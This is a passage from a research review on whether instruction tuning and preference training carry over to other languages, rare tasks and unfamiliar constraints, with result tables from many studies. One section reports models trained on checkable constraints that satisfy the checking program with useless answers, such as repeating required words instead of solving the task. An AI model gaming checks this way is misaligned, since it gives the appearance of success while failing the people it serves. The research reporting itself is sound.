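OpenAI tried a simpler remedy on its smallest model. It strengthened the KL penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, which in this experiment was GPT-3. Even at 100 times the usual strength, the penalty did not restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it lowered the answers' reward model scores. A likely reason is that the penalty acts only on answers to the training prompts, while the pretraining updates cover the text GPT-3 originally learned from.

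A model can score lower without having lost an ability. OpenAI cut off every output at the first line break, so a model that began with an introductory remark would lose points even if a perfect translation followed. Misunderstanding the task can't explain much of the drop in French, because 15 worked examples raised the plain PPO model's score only from 24.2 to 26.6. A model can become more willing to do what French users ask while getting worse at handling French, and a single preference score would not show this.

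### Worked examples as a substitute for tuning

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and better base models may need less help to follow instructions. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) tested this in English with URIAL, which puts a few restyled question-and-answer examples before each request and does not change the base model's weights. The standard version uses three examples, about 1,000 tokens. In a conversation, URIAL adds the earlier exchanges as further examples.

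With this prompt, the base version of Mistral-7B got an average rating of 4.63. Mistral-7B-Instruct, the developer's supervised fine-tune of the same base model, got 4.44 and did worse on every aspect rated. In one example, the tuned model denied that Facebook had ever changed its name. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* suggests that fine-tuning made it forget something the base model knew, and concludes that when the base model is strong, tuning may matter less than people believed.

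This result goes further than OpenAI's, where the tuned model still won. But Mistral-7B-Instruct had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, so its loss is little evidence about preference training, and its developer may have tuned it badly. Context length has also changed since GPT-3, which could handle about 2,000 tokens at once, counting the prompt and the answer. The eight-example version of URIAL takes up 2,026 tokens, which would have left GPT-3 practically no room to reply.

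English examples might not help a base model with a request in Yoruba, and could even encourage it to reply in English. In *LUXINSTRUCT* (2025), Philippy, Bernardy and colleagues measured how much worked examples help in Luxembourgish, which has about 400,000 speakers. They used Google's own instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, a family of open models, so their results don't show what a base model can do. They do show how much the choice of prompt matters in a low-resource language.

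A native speaker wrote 50 test instructions. The researchers gave the models up to eight examples, or none. The example answers were always in Luxembourgish, but the example instructions were in various languages. Three model judges scored the replies out of 100.

| Model and prompt | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 12B, no examples | 69.2 | 57.3 |
| 12B, eight examples, instructions in Luxembourgish | 75.7 | 60.3 |
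| 12B, eight examples, instructions in English | 77.9 | 63.0 |
| 27B, no examples | 75.1 | 67.1 |
| 27B, eight examples, instructions in Luxembourgish | 87.1 | 76.4 |
| 27B, eight examples, instructions in English | 89.3 | 79.9 |

A tuned model can perform well below its best when it gets only the request, without examples. Researchers who prompt the base model carefully but give the tuned model no examples may therefore underestimate what tuning added.

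Surprisingly, English instructions worked better than Luxembourgish ones. Translation quality could be part of the reason, since one language model wrote the instructions in English and another translated them into Luxembourgish. The best prompt for a language may still contain a good deal of English, at least for models trained mostly on English. To check the judges, two people compared pairs of replies and largely agreed with them, but they saw only pairs on which all three judges had already agreed.

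### Base and tuned models compared in 101 languages

Researchers can directly compare a base model with its tuned version in each language only if the developer releases both. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, used such pairs from six families of open models. They tested the models on MultiBLiMP, which has 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in one word ending, which makes one of them ungrammatical, as in "many details remain" and "many details remains".

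They measured grammatical knowledge in two ways. By likelihood, a model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability:

$$P(S_{\text{cor}}\mid C)>P(S_{\text{inc}}\mid C)$$

Here $C$ is the text that comes first, which can be empty or a cue such as "The following is a sentence in German", written in English or the language of the test. The other method gives the model an explicit instruction in English to choose the correct sentence and reply only with 1 or 2. Guessing would score 50% under both methods. The figures below are for the largest model of each family, averaged over all languages.

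| Method | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, no cue | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| Likelihood, cue in English | 83.6% | 80.1% |
| Likelihood, cue in the language tested | 84.0% | 80.6% |
| Explicit instruction | 70.1% | 69.6% |

On average, tuning did not improve the models' ability to follow this instruction. That may be because the task is easy to recognise. Exam questions with numbered options are common on the web, so a base model that continues the text plausibly will often reply with a number. The test doesn't cover writing a letter or summarising a leaflet on request, which is much less like ordinary text prediction.

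A model's answers to explicit questions can also fall well short of what it knows. The base version of Meta's Llama 3 scored 81% by likelihood but 55% when asked explicitly, and its tuned version scored 57% when asked. A researcher who relied on the explicit question would conclude that Llama 3 knows almost no grammar in most languages.

Chen and Jumelet conclude that low-resource languages lose the most from tuning, but this depends on how one counts. They sorted the languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, and measured the loss as a share of what the base model achieved above chance:

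$$\text{normalised loss}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{base}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{tuned}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{base}}-0.5}$$

They calculate this for each language and then average the results. The last column here comes from applying the formula directly to the average likelihood scores for each group, without a cue.

| Text in Common Crawl | Languages | Base | Tuned | Loss in points | Normalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
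| Up to 10 million tokens | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% |
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% |

The languages with the least text lost the fewest percentage points, but their base scores were closest to chance, so they had the least room to fall. The normalised loss corrects for this. Chen and Jumelet support their conclusion by looking at individual sentence pairs. Among pairs that the base models had judged correctly by the same margin, the odds that tuning reversed the judgement were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the lowest group as in the highest. This held in every family.

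It's less certain that the models lost grammatical knowledge. Chen and Jumelet scored the base models on raw text but scored the tuned models on sentences inside a chat template, the formatting that marks turns in a conversation. Some of the drop may come from this change of format. Google's Gemma 4 fell from 86% to 76% by likelihood, the largest drop of any family, but only from 84% to 82% under the explicit instruction. If tuning had erased that much grammar, the tuned model should also have done much worse under the instruction. Scoring the tuned models on raw text would show how much the template contributed.

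Normalised loss also varied widely between model families, from 1.4% for TinyAya, a small model that Cohere Labs designed for many languages, to 30.9% for Gemma 4. The developers haven't published their tuning recipes, so outsiders can't tell which part of the process caused the difference.

### Basque, Galician and Catalan

Scores from another study, *Merge and Conquer* (Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues, 2026), also suggest that the effect depends on the model family. *Merge and Conquer* reports results for three base models and their tuned versions on multiple-choice tests of reading, common sense, general knowledge and language. Every model saw five worked examples. The study addressed a different question and didn't compare the pairs, but subtracting each base score from the tuned one gives these changes, in percentage points.

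| Model | Basque | Galician | Catalan | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +1.2 | +2.4 | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | −7.0 | −5.3 | −3.4 | −4.5 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | −3.5 | −1.0 | −4.4 | −3.1 | −5.2 |

Tuning improved Llama in all five languages and made both models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family worse in all five. The smaller languages did not consistently do worse. Basque scores fell the most in the 8B Qwen model, but English scores fell the most in the 14B one. Small differences within a row mean little because the mix of tests differs between languages.

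These tests measure ability, so Valero and colleagues used IFEval to measure instruction following. It checks requirements a program can verify, such as including a keyword or avoiding capital letters. They didn't run it on the original base models, so their results can't show how much tuning improved instruction following in Basque. The results do show that language ability and instruction following can change separately.

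The researchers trained each base model further on ordinary text in one language, with no instructions, and then merged its weights with those of the tuned model. In one method, called task arithmetic, they took the changes that each kind of training had made and added both to the original weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+w_1(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})+w_2(\theta_{\text{Basque}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

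For Qwen3 8B, this raised the score on the multiple-choice Basque tests from 44.1, the ordinary tuned model's score, to 55.7. The score on the Basque version of IFEval, which measures instruction following, changed little, from 54.1 to 55.9. Merging the models with a plain weighted average of their weights gave a similar score on the multiple-choice tests, 55.8, but lowered the Basque IFEval score to 43.4.

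### When training makes a model harder to prompt

OpenAI's account of InstructGPT suggests that users of a tuned model need to worry less about prompts. But preference training makes some answers more likely and others less likely, and a prompt may no longer be able to bring back the less likely ones. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer distinguish a model's default, or what it does when the prompt gives no guidance, from its steerability, or how well it follows a prompt that asks for something else. For example, an assistant that suggests recipes with meat by default does little harm if it switches to vegan ones when a user asks.

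One study used cultural values to test how far training carries over. Its questions were about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a value such as individualism versus collectivism. The researchers trained models to prefer one side and tested them on new questions, some from areas of life left out of the training. Each model answered with a neutral prompt and with prompts to follow one side or the other.

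Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every neutral question. With more training, they also became less able to follow an instruction to take the other side. RLHF and DPO had the same two effects. When the models had to answer in their own words, their ability to take the other side declined later, and some could still argue for a position they no longer picked from a list.

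Most of the failures occurred because the models had become worse at recognising which answer matched the side they were supposed to take, not because they refused. Training them only to recognise the matching answers brought back much of the lost steerability, while the default mostly stayed the same. The ability was therefore fairly easy to recover, though it took more training, not just a prompt.

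Dierking and colleagues deliberately used one-sided training, unlike the mixed data developers normally use, and did not compare languages. Still, feedback that is almost entirely English is one-sided in a similar way. InstructGPT's English reply to the Swedish prompt could be a default that adding one sentence to the prompt would change, or a tendency that is hard to override. Comparing how often the model writes Swedish on request before and after tuning would help distinguish the two.

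### What a fair comparison would need

These studies each have part of what a good test of OpenAI's claim requires. OpenAI had real requests and human graders but hardly any languages besides English. Chen and Jumelet had 101 languages but no written answers, and the Luxembourgish experiment had written answers but no base model. A fair test would combine the following:

- The base and tuned models start from the same weights, so that a difference in pretraining can't explain the result.
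- Speakers of each language write the prompt for the base model and improve it on practice requests that don't appear in the test. They try English, the target language and mixtures of the two, and report how many versions they tried.
- The tuned model gets the same amount of prompt writing, as well as a trial with the bare request, since that is how most people would use it.
- Both models answer the same new requests, and the same people grade them without knowing which model wrote which answer. Model judges make errors, particularly in low-resource languages.
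- The graders record separately whether each reply is in the right language, attempts the task, meets the constraints and is correct.

Researchers should report the results for each language separately. Suppose a tuned model succeeds on 80% of French requests and 50% of Yoruba ones, while the base model with its best prompt succeeds on 60% and 48%. Tuning added 20 points in French but only 2 in Yoruba, yet an average over a mostly French test set would suggest a large benefit in both languages.

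Separate results need more data. If $b$ is the share of requests on which only the tuned model succeeds, and $c$ the share on which only the base model does, the difference between the two success rates is $b-c$. With $n$ requests its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If $b$ is 20% and $c$ is 10%, the tuned model is ten points better. With 100 test requests, the 95% margin of error is about 10.6 points, so the test couldn't rule out no difference. With 400 requests, the margin is about 5.3 points. OpenAI's test set probably held no more than 128 requests in all other languages combined, too few to compare the models in each language separately.

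A clear gain in Yoruba could come from a few thousand Yoruba examples in the tuning data rather than from the English ones, since developers often include examples in many languages when they tune a model. To find out which, researchers need to tune another copy of the same base model on data without any Yoruba and give it the same test.

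## Experiments on tasks that were rare or absent in training

Before InstructGPT, researchers were already deliberately leaving some kinds of task, rather than languages, out of a model's training data and then testing the model on them.

FLAN and T0, the collections on which OpenAI fine-tuned copies of GPT-3, come from experiments with this design. The FLAN team sorted existing datasets into groups such as translation and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). To test a model on inference, they trained it only on the other groups, because any inference dataset would have taught it almost the same skill. The T0 team also held out whole kinds of task, and both teams found that their models could follow instructions for kinds of task missing from fine-tuning.

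A common way to summarise such an experiment is the generalisation gap, which is the score on familiar tasks minus the score on new ones:

$$\text{gap}=s_{\text{familiar}}-s_{\text{new}}$$

If the new tasks are harder than the trained ones, a model will score lower on them even when its training carries over perfectly. Researchers can allow for this by comparing two training methods on both sets of tasks, or by training a second model with the missing tasks included.

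### InstructGPT against FLAN and T0

OpenAI's labellers preferred InstructGPT to the copy of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN 78 ± 4% of the time, and to the copy tuned on T0 79 ± 4% of the time. But most of the test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, as did most of InstructGPT's training prompts. OpenAI didn't hold out any kind of task from InstructGPT's training, while the FLAN and T0 copies were tested on requests quite unlike their training data. The results therefore don't show that human feedback carries over to new tasks better than public datasets do.

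Public datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Ouyang and colleagues report that these two tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

The comparison also mixes the effect of the data with that of the training method, because the two copies had only supervised fine-tuning. However, OpenAI's own SFT model also had no reinforcement learning, and labellers rated it above both copies even though its training set was about 70 times smaller. The breadth of the data and its similarity to what customers wanted therefore mattered a great deal. The result is slightly discouraging for transfer to rare tasks, because hundreds of thousands of examples of other tasks helped GPT-3 with customers' requests only about as much as a good prompt did.

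### Which stage of training carries over?

The InstructGPT examples all came from the final model, so they could not show which training stage was responsible. Kirk and colleagues compared the stages directly. They started from Meta's base model LLaMA 7B and tested an SFT model, an RLHF model made by training the SFT model further with PPO, and best-of-16. In best-of-16, the SFT model generates 16 answers and the reward model's scores determine which one is used. This doesn't change any weights, so it shows how much selection by the reward model contributes on its own.

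For summarisation, they used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and about 64,000 human comparisons, then tested the systems on other Reddit posts and on news articles. For instruction following, they took models that another team had released as part of a project called AlpacaFarm. These models had learned from instructions that a language model wrote, and Kirk and colleagues tested them on three sets:

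- new instructions generated in the same way as the training data;
- AlpacaEval, a mixture of instructions from several public collections;
- "sequential" instructions with several connected steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance.

GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer. People wrote the reference summaries, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote the reference answers to instructions. The published bar charts show win rates without exact values, but the order of the systems is clear.

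| New inputs | Win rate, best to worst | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Sequential instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

RLHF beat SFT on every test. For news and AlpacaEval, however, it had also been ahead on familiar inputs, and its lead mostly carried over. When GPT-4 compared the systems with each other instead of with a reference, RLHF and best-of-16 each gained about 3.5 percentage points against SFT between the familiar inputs and AlpacaEval. RLHF generalised much better than SFT only on the sequential instructions.

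Part of that advantage could come from length. Kirk and colleagues mention that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which have more room to cover every step. GPT-4 may also rate longer answers higher even when they are no more complete. Counting the completed steps would have helped to separate these possibilities.

The reward model worked well on news, matching people's preferences on 71.6% of pairs of summaries, compared with 75.8% for Reddit. People also agree with each other less often about news summaries, at around 66% compared with 70%, so noisier labels could explain most of the drop. A reward model can therefore remain useful on inputs it was not trained on, at least when the task is still summarisation in the same language. In this experiment, best-of-16 got worse on news mainly because the SFT model generated worse candidate summaries.

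A small check with human judges makes the news result less certain. Kirk and colleagues used 25 inputs for each combination of model and test set, and two people compared each model summary with the reference summary.

| Model and test | Wins according to GPT-4 | Wins according to people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, Reddit | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| SFT, Reddit | 40% | 40% | 72% |
| RLHF, news | 24% | 30% | 74% |
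| SFT, news | 8% | 30% | 72% |

On news, GPT-4 gave RLHF three times as many wins as SFT, but people gave the two models the same number. The 72% agreement in the last row is also weak evidence that GPT-4 judges summaries as people do. If GPT-4 chose the model's summary 8% of the time and people chose it 30% of the time, they would agree about 67% of the time even if their choices were unrelated. Twenty-five inputs are too few to overturn the main result, but a larger human evaluation would have been worth the cost.

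Kirk and colleagues also trained OPT models, another Meta family, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion weights. They split the Reddit data so that models were, for example, trained on short posts and tested on long ones, or trained on a relationships forum and tested on other forums. The gap shrank as the RLHF models grew, a clearer trend than for SFT. This is some evidence on Ouyang and colleagues' question of whether generalisation improves with scale. However, a reward model scored the outputs, and it may favour systems trained against a similar one.

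All of these experiments were in English, and the prompt that generated the sequential instructions required English. The experiments show that RLHF can help with less familiar requests in the language of the feedback, but they provide no evidence about French.

### Less varied answers

RLHF also made the summaries much more alike. Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They measured variety in wording by counting distinct sequences of one to five words, and variety in meaning by comparing numerical representations of the sentences. They repeated both measurements on a set with one summary from each post. The scores for the largest OPT models are averages over the different ways of dividing the data.

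| Measure | SFT, same post | RLHF, same post | SFT, different posts | RLHF, different posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Variety of meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

When given the same post repeatedly, the RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary each time, though its summaries still differed from post to post. The results for LLaMA were similar, but its summaries also became slightly less varied between posts. Strengthening the KL penalty lowered win rates and made summaries of the same post even less varied.

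*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also tracks diversity through the stages of training. It finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect different kinds of diversity, one being the spread of the model's next-token predictions and the other the variety of its complete answers.

When a model's answers to a prompt vary little, a single sample is more representative, but a user who gets a bad answer gains little by trying again. If InstructGPT behaved this way in Swedish, it would have replied in English to the frog prompt on nearly every attempt. This is speculative, since Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful loss of diversity in the instruction-following models, perhaps because their measures work better on short texts.

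### Constraints outside the familiar list

IFEval, which Valero and colleagues used in Basque, contains only 25 kinds of constraint, and developers can train on them. The Nemotron-4 340B technical report, for example, describes making training data from IFEval's list. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) therefore introduced IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. IFBench adds 58 new kinds of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, to 300 unpublished requests from real users. As in IFEval, a short program checks whether the answer complies.

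When IFBench appeared in mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, while many far smaller models scored over 80% on IFEval. The results for Tülu 3 8B are more useful because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released a version from each stage of training.

| Version of Tülu | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 |
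| Final release | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| SFT and DPO, then training on checkable constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 |

Preference training with DPO improved both scores. It removed about 31% of the SFT model's failures on IFEval but only 6% of those on IFBench, so most of the benefit was on familiar constraints. The last row comes from reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from a checking program instead of a reward model. Pyatkin and colleagues trained on IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones that don't appear in IFBench. The large gain on IFBench shows that training on some constraints can carry over to others.

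The IFBench researchers conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, learning its particular constraints rather than the general skill. The gap between scores on the two tests can't establish this alone, since the researchers deliberately made IFBench challenging. Their training experiments are better evidence, because the test stays the same while the training data change. In one, they trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently scored lower than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well as training on exactly that range, and often better.

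Another experiment removed one category of constraint from training at a time. The IFEval score fell the most when the missing category was length limits or keywords. Removing constraints on capital letters, or on formats such as bullet points, made little difference. How much direct practice a model needs evidently depends on the kind of instruction, even within a single language and a narrow family of tasks.

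Pyatkin and colleagues also compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that, much like RLOO, scores several answers to each prompt against one another. Both used the same prompts and checking programs and started from the Tülu model that had already been trained with DPO. On the familiar constraints in IFEval, GRPO scored 89.7 and DPO 79.7. GRPO had little or no advantage on the new constraints in IFBench, where it scored 30.6 and DPO 29.3. With 300 prompts, a difference that small could easily be chance.

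Later tests cover instructions that IFBench leaves out. *LIFT* (2026) uses "scoped" constraints, which apply to only part of an answer, whereas IFBench's constraints apply to the whole answer. *LIFT* also cites two other 2026 projects in which rewards based on experts' grading criteria improved results on tests held out from training. Such criteria can cover qualities that a simple program can't check.

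### Understanding a request and obeying it

Suppose someone asks for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. A model might write a good recipe but break the constraint by repeating "the", or it might meet the constraint with a list of unique words that nobody could cook from. A program that checks for repeated words would pass only the list.

Training on such checks can lead a model to give useless answers. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and requires an answer of at least 972 words that includes several unrelated words. The trained model mostly repeated the required words and never worked out the price. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to the same prompts with the constraints removed. After training, the model met more constraints but received lower ratings. Its score on AlpacaEval also fell,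 from 33.5 to 21.3.

The result was even clearer for a base model from the Qwen 2.5 family. After training on checkable constraints alone, it scored 53.7 on IFBench, higher than Tülu, but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval, so it had learned to follow constraints without learning to give useful answers.

As a remedy, the researchers combined the program's reward $V$ with an ordinary reward model's score $S$:

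$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

An answer that earns reward for its constraints now gets a bonus if the reward model scores its general quality above 7, which is about that model's average score, and a penalty if not. With this reward, Tülu recovered to 31.6 on AlpacaEval but fell to 30 on IFBench, so it lost most of what it had gained on new constraints.

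A model may understand a constraint and still break it. In a second version of IFBench, the model sees a request and an answer, and is then asked to rewrite the answer to meet a constraint. After the constraint training, one instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 45.9 on the ordinary version and 71.7 on the rewriting version. Presumably it understood many of the constraints it broke in the ordinary version, but had trouble meeting them while also doing the task. However, a Qwen model trained the same way from the base version scored higher on the ordinary version (55.8) than on the rewriting version (50.0).

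### Programming languages that hardly anyone uses

A model can also understand a request but lack the skill to carry it out. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested this with 80 programming problems that can be solved in any of five esoteric languages, invented mostly as puzzles or jokes. A program in Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Brainfuck has eight commands that act on a row of memory cells, so adding one cell to the next takes the loop `[->+<]`.

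The problems were stated in English, and the best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript, so they understood what the problems asked for. The table gives results for GPT-5.4 with the language's documentation in every prompt. In the last column, the model had up to five attempts and saw error messages and output from the language's interpreter after each failure.

| Language | Public GitHub projects | No examples | Three worked examples | Five attempts with feedback |
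|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

Python has 684,596 projects by the same count. The best result of any model in any of the five languages was GPT-5.4's 11.2% in Befunge-98, where it solved nine of the 20 easiest problems. No model solved a problem from the three harder levels. These models date from March 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

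Sharma and Chopra also sorted GPT-5.4's mistakes. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it usually wrote programs that the interpreter accepted. It often chose roughly the right method but made an error in applying it, such as moving to the wrong memory cell. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its programs failed before they could run. In Whitespace, for example, it often included visible characters.

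They attribute the failures mainly to scarce training data, but their project counts only partly fit that explanation. Befunge-98 gave the best results although it has fewer projects than Whitespace. The languages are also difficult by design, and a good Python programmer with a manual would struggle in them too, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

Worked examples added only 0.8 percentage points on average across the models and languages. In an earlier study that Sharma and Chopra cite, examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a compact language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. A model can apparently reuse its knowledge of Python when the new language resembles Python.

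These results don't contradict OpenAI's claim about code, which concerned Python. Esoteric programming languages are scarce in pretraining data as well as in feedback data, which makes them more like Yoruba than French. If a model knows almost nothing about a language, it has no ability in that language that feedback on other tasks could bring out.

### Good behaviour on one distribution, refusal on another

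Training can also make a model worse at answering prompts that it wasn't trained on but had the ability to answer. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built a model to show this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). A policy here is a rule for answering prompts, and a conditional policy answers different kinds of prompt differently.

The researchers took 375 multiple-choice science questions and made two copies of each, one labelled "Distribution: A" and the other "Distribution: B". They wrote two answers to each copy, one from a character named Alice and one from a character named Bob. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, while Bob does the opposite. Each answer begins with the character's name. After supervised fine-tuning on all 1,500 answers, Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, answered as Alice about half the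 time and as Bob the other half.

The next stage used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, with a reward for correct answers. The model learned to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. A researcher who tested the model only on A would have seen a clear improvement. This stage included no B questions, so the reward never penalised refusals on them.

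The mathematics of an idealised version explains the result. Suppose a model uses policy $i$ with probability $w_i$, where $w_i=e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$, and training can change only the numbers $\eta_i$. If $r_i$ is the policy's average reward on the training prompts, gradient ascent gives

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r),\qquad \bar r=\sum_j w_j r_j$$

Training raises the weight of policies that earn more than the current average and lowers the weight of those that earn less. Bob refuses A questions and earns nothing on them, so his weight shrinks towards zero. The model can answer B questions only through Bob, so it becomes less able to answer them too. Updates from one kind of prompt can harm the answers to another in this way because the weights are shared.

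The same thing happened with larger models, including a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, and when the two kinds of question came from different exams instead of carrying labels. Barzdukas and colleagues also tested questions marked with years. Training on 2025 questions improved the model's performance on those, but it still did poorly on questions from 2026 and 2027. Adding 2026 questions to the training didn't fix its performance on 2027 questions.

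The researchers put these policies into the model themselves, and they don't expect natural failures to look much like their examples. The experiments prove that such failures are possible, but they don't show how often ordinary pretraining produces such policies.

The idealised version suggests what might happen with feedback in English. Suppose a base model has one policy that follows requests in any language and another that follows only English ones. Both earn the same reward on English prompts, so English feedback favours neither. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, when two policies are equally rewarded, the one that started with more weight increases its lead while worse policies remain to be eliminated. Whether the model follows requests in French would then depend on which policy pretraining had made more likely. Even a small share of French prompts would favour the first policy,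 since only that policy earns a reward on them. InstructGPT's feedback probably included some French prompts.

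## Supervised fine-tuning experiments across languages

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before any preference training, so a model may already follow French instructions before a reward model has scored any answers. If SFT on English example answers alone is enough for that, the ability can't be attributed to people's comparisons of answers.

Researchers can test how well instruction following carries over to other languages by fine-tuning a base model on English examples only and then giving it requests in those languages. The results depend a good deal on whether the model has to write an answer or choose one.

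### Choosing answers in languages missing from fine-tuning

In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the easier case, choosing an answer, with the base model families BLOOM, pretrained on 46 languages, and mT5, pretrained on 101. They fine-tuned a version of each on P3, the collection of English tasks used to train T0, then tested it on kinds of task left out of fine-tuning, including natural language inference and choosing how a text continues.

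Before fine-tuning, the largest BLOOM model did little better than guessing. Fine-tuning it only on P3, an English dataset, raised its average score across several languages by more than 50% on tasks that involve choosing how a text continues. Those languages were in BLOOM's pretraining data but not in P3, so training in English improved performance in other languages without any preference data.

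These tests were easier than responding to a request written in French, however, because the instructions were in English and only the passages were in other languages, much as in OpenAI's questions about Python. The model also didn't have to write an answer. The researchers took whichever listed answer it gave the highest probability, so it couldn't fail by replying in the wrong language.

The language of the instructions mattered. BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned on tasks in 46 languages with English instructions, got 53.0% right on XNLI, an inference test. When people translated the instructions into the language of each passage, it got 40.4%. Guessing would score 33.3%, so BLOOMZ lost almost two thirds of its advantage over guessing. On a test of choosing how a story ends, machine-translated instructions lowered its score by less than one percentage point, perhaps because a base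 model has already learned to continue stories.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested languages that BLOOM's developers had not meant to include. BLOOMZ's fine-tuning data covered the same 46 languages as BLOOM's pretraining data, so these languages should have been missing from both. Fine-tuning still improved the XNLI score in every language, including Thai. When the pretraining data was checked, only about 0.006% of it turned out to be Thai, but that would still be some 20 million tokens, so Thai was rare in pretraining rather than unseen. The same test is less demanding for mT0, the tuned version of mT5, because mT5's pretraining included at least 55 languages that were missing from the fine-tuning data.

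### Writing answers after English-only training

Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, had models write full answers. Their main model was the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2, whose pretraining text was about 2% non-English. They fine-tuned it on Dolly, a set of 15,000 English instructions with answers, then gave it requests in English, French, Portuguese and Russian.

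Native or fluent speakers graded the replies to 30 instructions in each language, giving separate scores from 0 to 2 for helpfulness, language, fluency, factual accuracy, logic and harmlessness. A reply in the wrong language lowered only the language average, because the researchers left it out of the others. The last four columns below are averages over French, Portuguese and Russian.

| Base model and training data | Helpfulness in English | Helpfulness | Right language | Fluency | Accuracy |
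|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B, 15,000 English examples | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.46 |
| LLaMA 2 13B, 1,000 English examples | 1.60 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, 15,000 English examples | 1.87 | 1.19 | 1.71 | 1.88 | 1.42 |
| Tower 7B, 15,000 English examples | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.89 | 1.94 | 1.31 |
| LLaMA 2 13B, the 15,000 examples plus translations | 1.79 | 1.09 | 1.96 | 1.82 | 1.24 |

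The model in the first row usually answered in the right language, wrote fluently and gave fairly helpful replies, although it had not been trained on human preferences or French instructions. SFT on English examples can therefore be enough to produce the kind of behaviour that OpenAI illustrated with the frog story, at least in languages with plenty of text on the web.

Factual accuracy was the main weakness, at 1.46 compared with 1.80 in English. When asked to explain the rules of a sport popular in the United States, the model did well in English but often invented rules in the other languages. It also made more mistakes in calculations and had trouble finding rhymes. The habit of explaining clearly apparently carries over between languages more easily than factual knowledge does.

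More exposure to other languages didn't fix this. Tower is a LLaMA 2 model with further pretraining on text in ten languages. After the same fine-tuning, it was more fluent than the LLaMA model of its size but no more accurate. Adding French, Portuguese and Russian translations of Dolly to the training data improved only the language score. Helpfulness fell, though some of the drop could be chance because each model had 90 graded replies outside English.

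The researchers also added conditions to the requests, such as a style or format. The main model met 62% of these conditions when they were written in English and 65% when they were in Russian, but the two languages differed much more on some types of condition. The model followed instructions to format the answer as a web page 57% of the time in English and 14% in Russian. It did better in Russian when told to answer in another language, complying 79% of the time compared with 47% in English.

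### Learning rate and the amount of data

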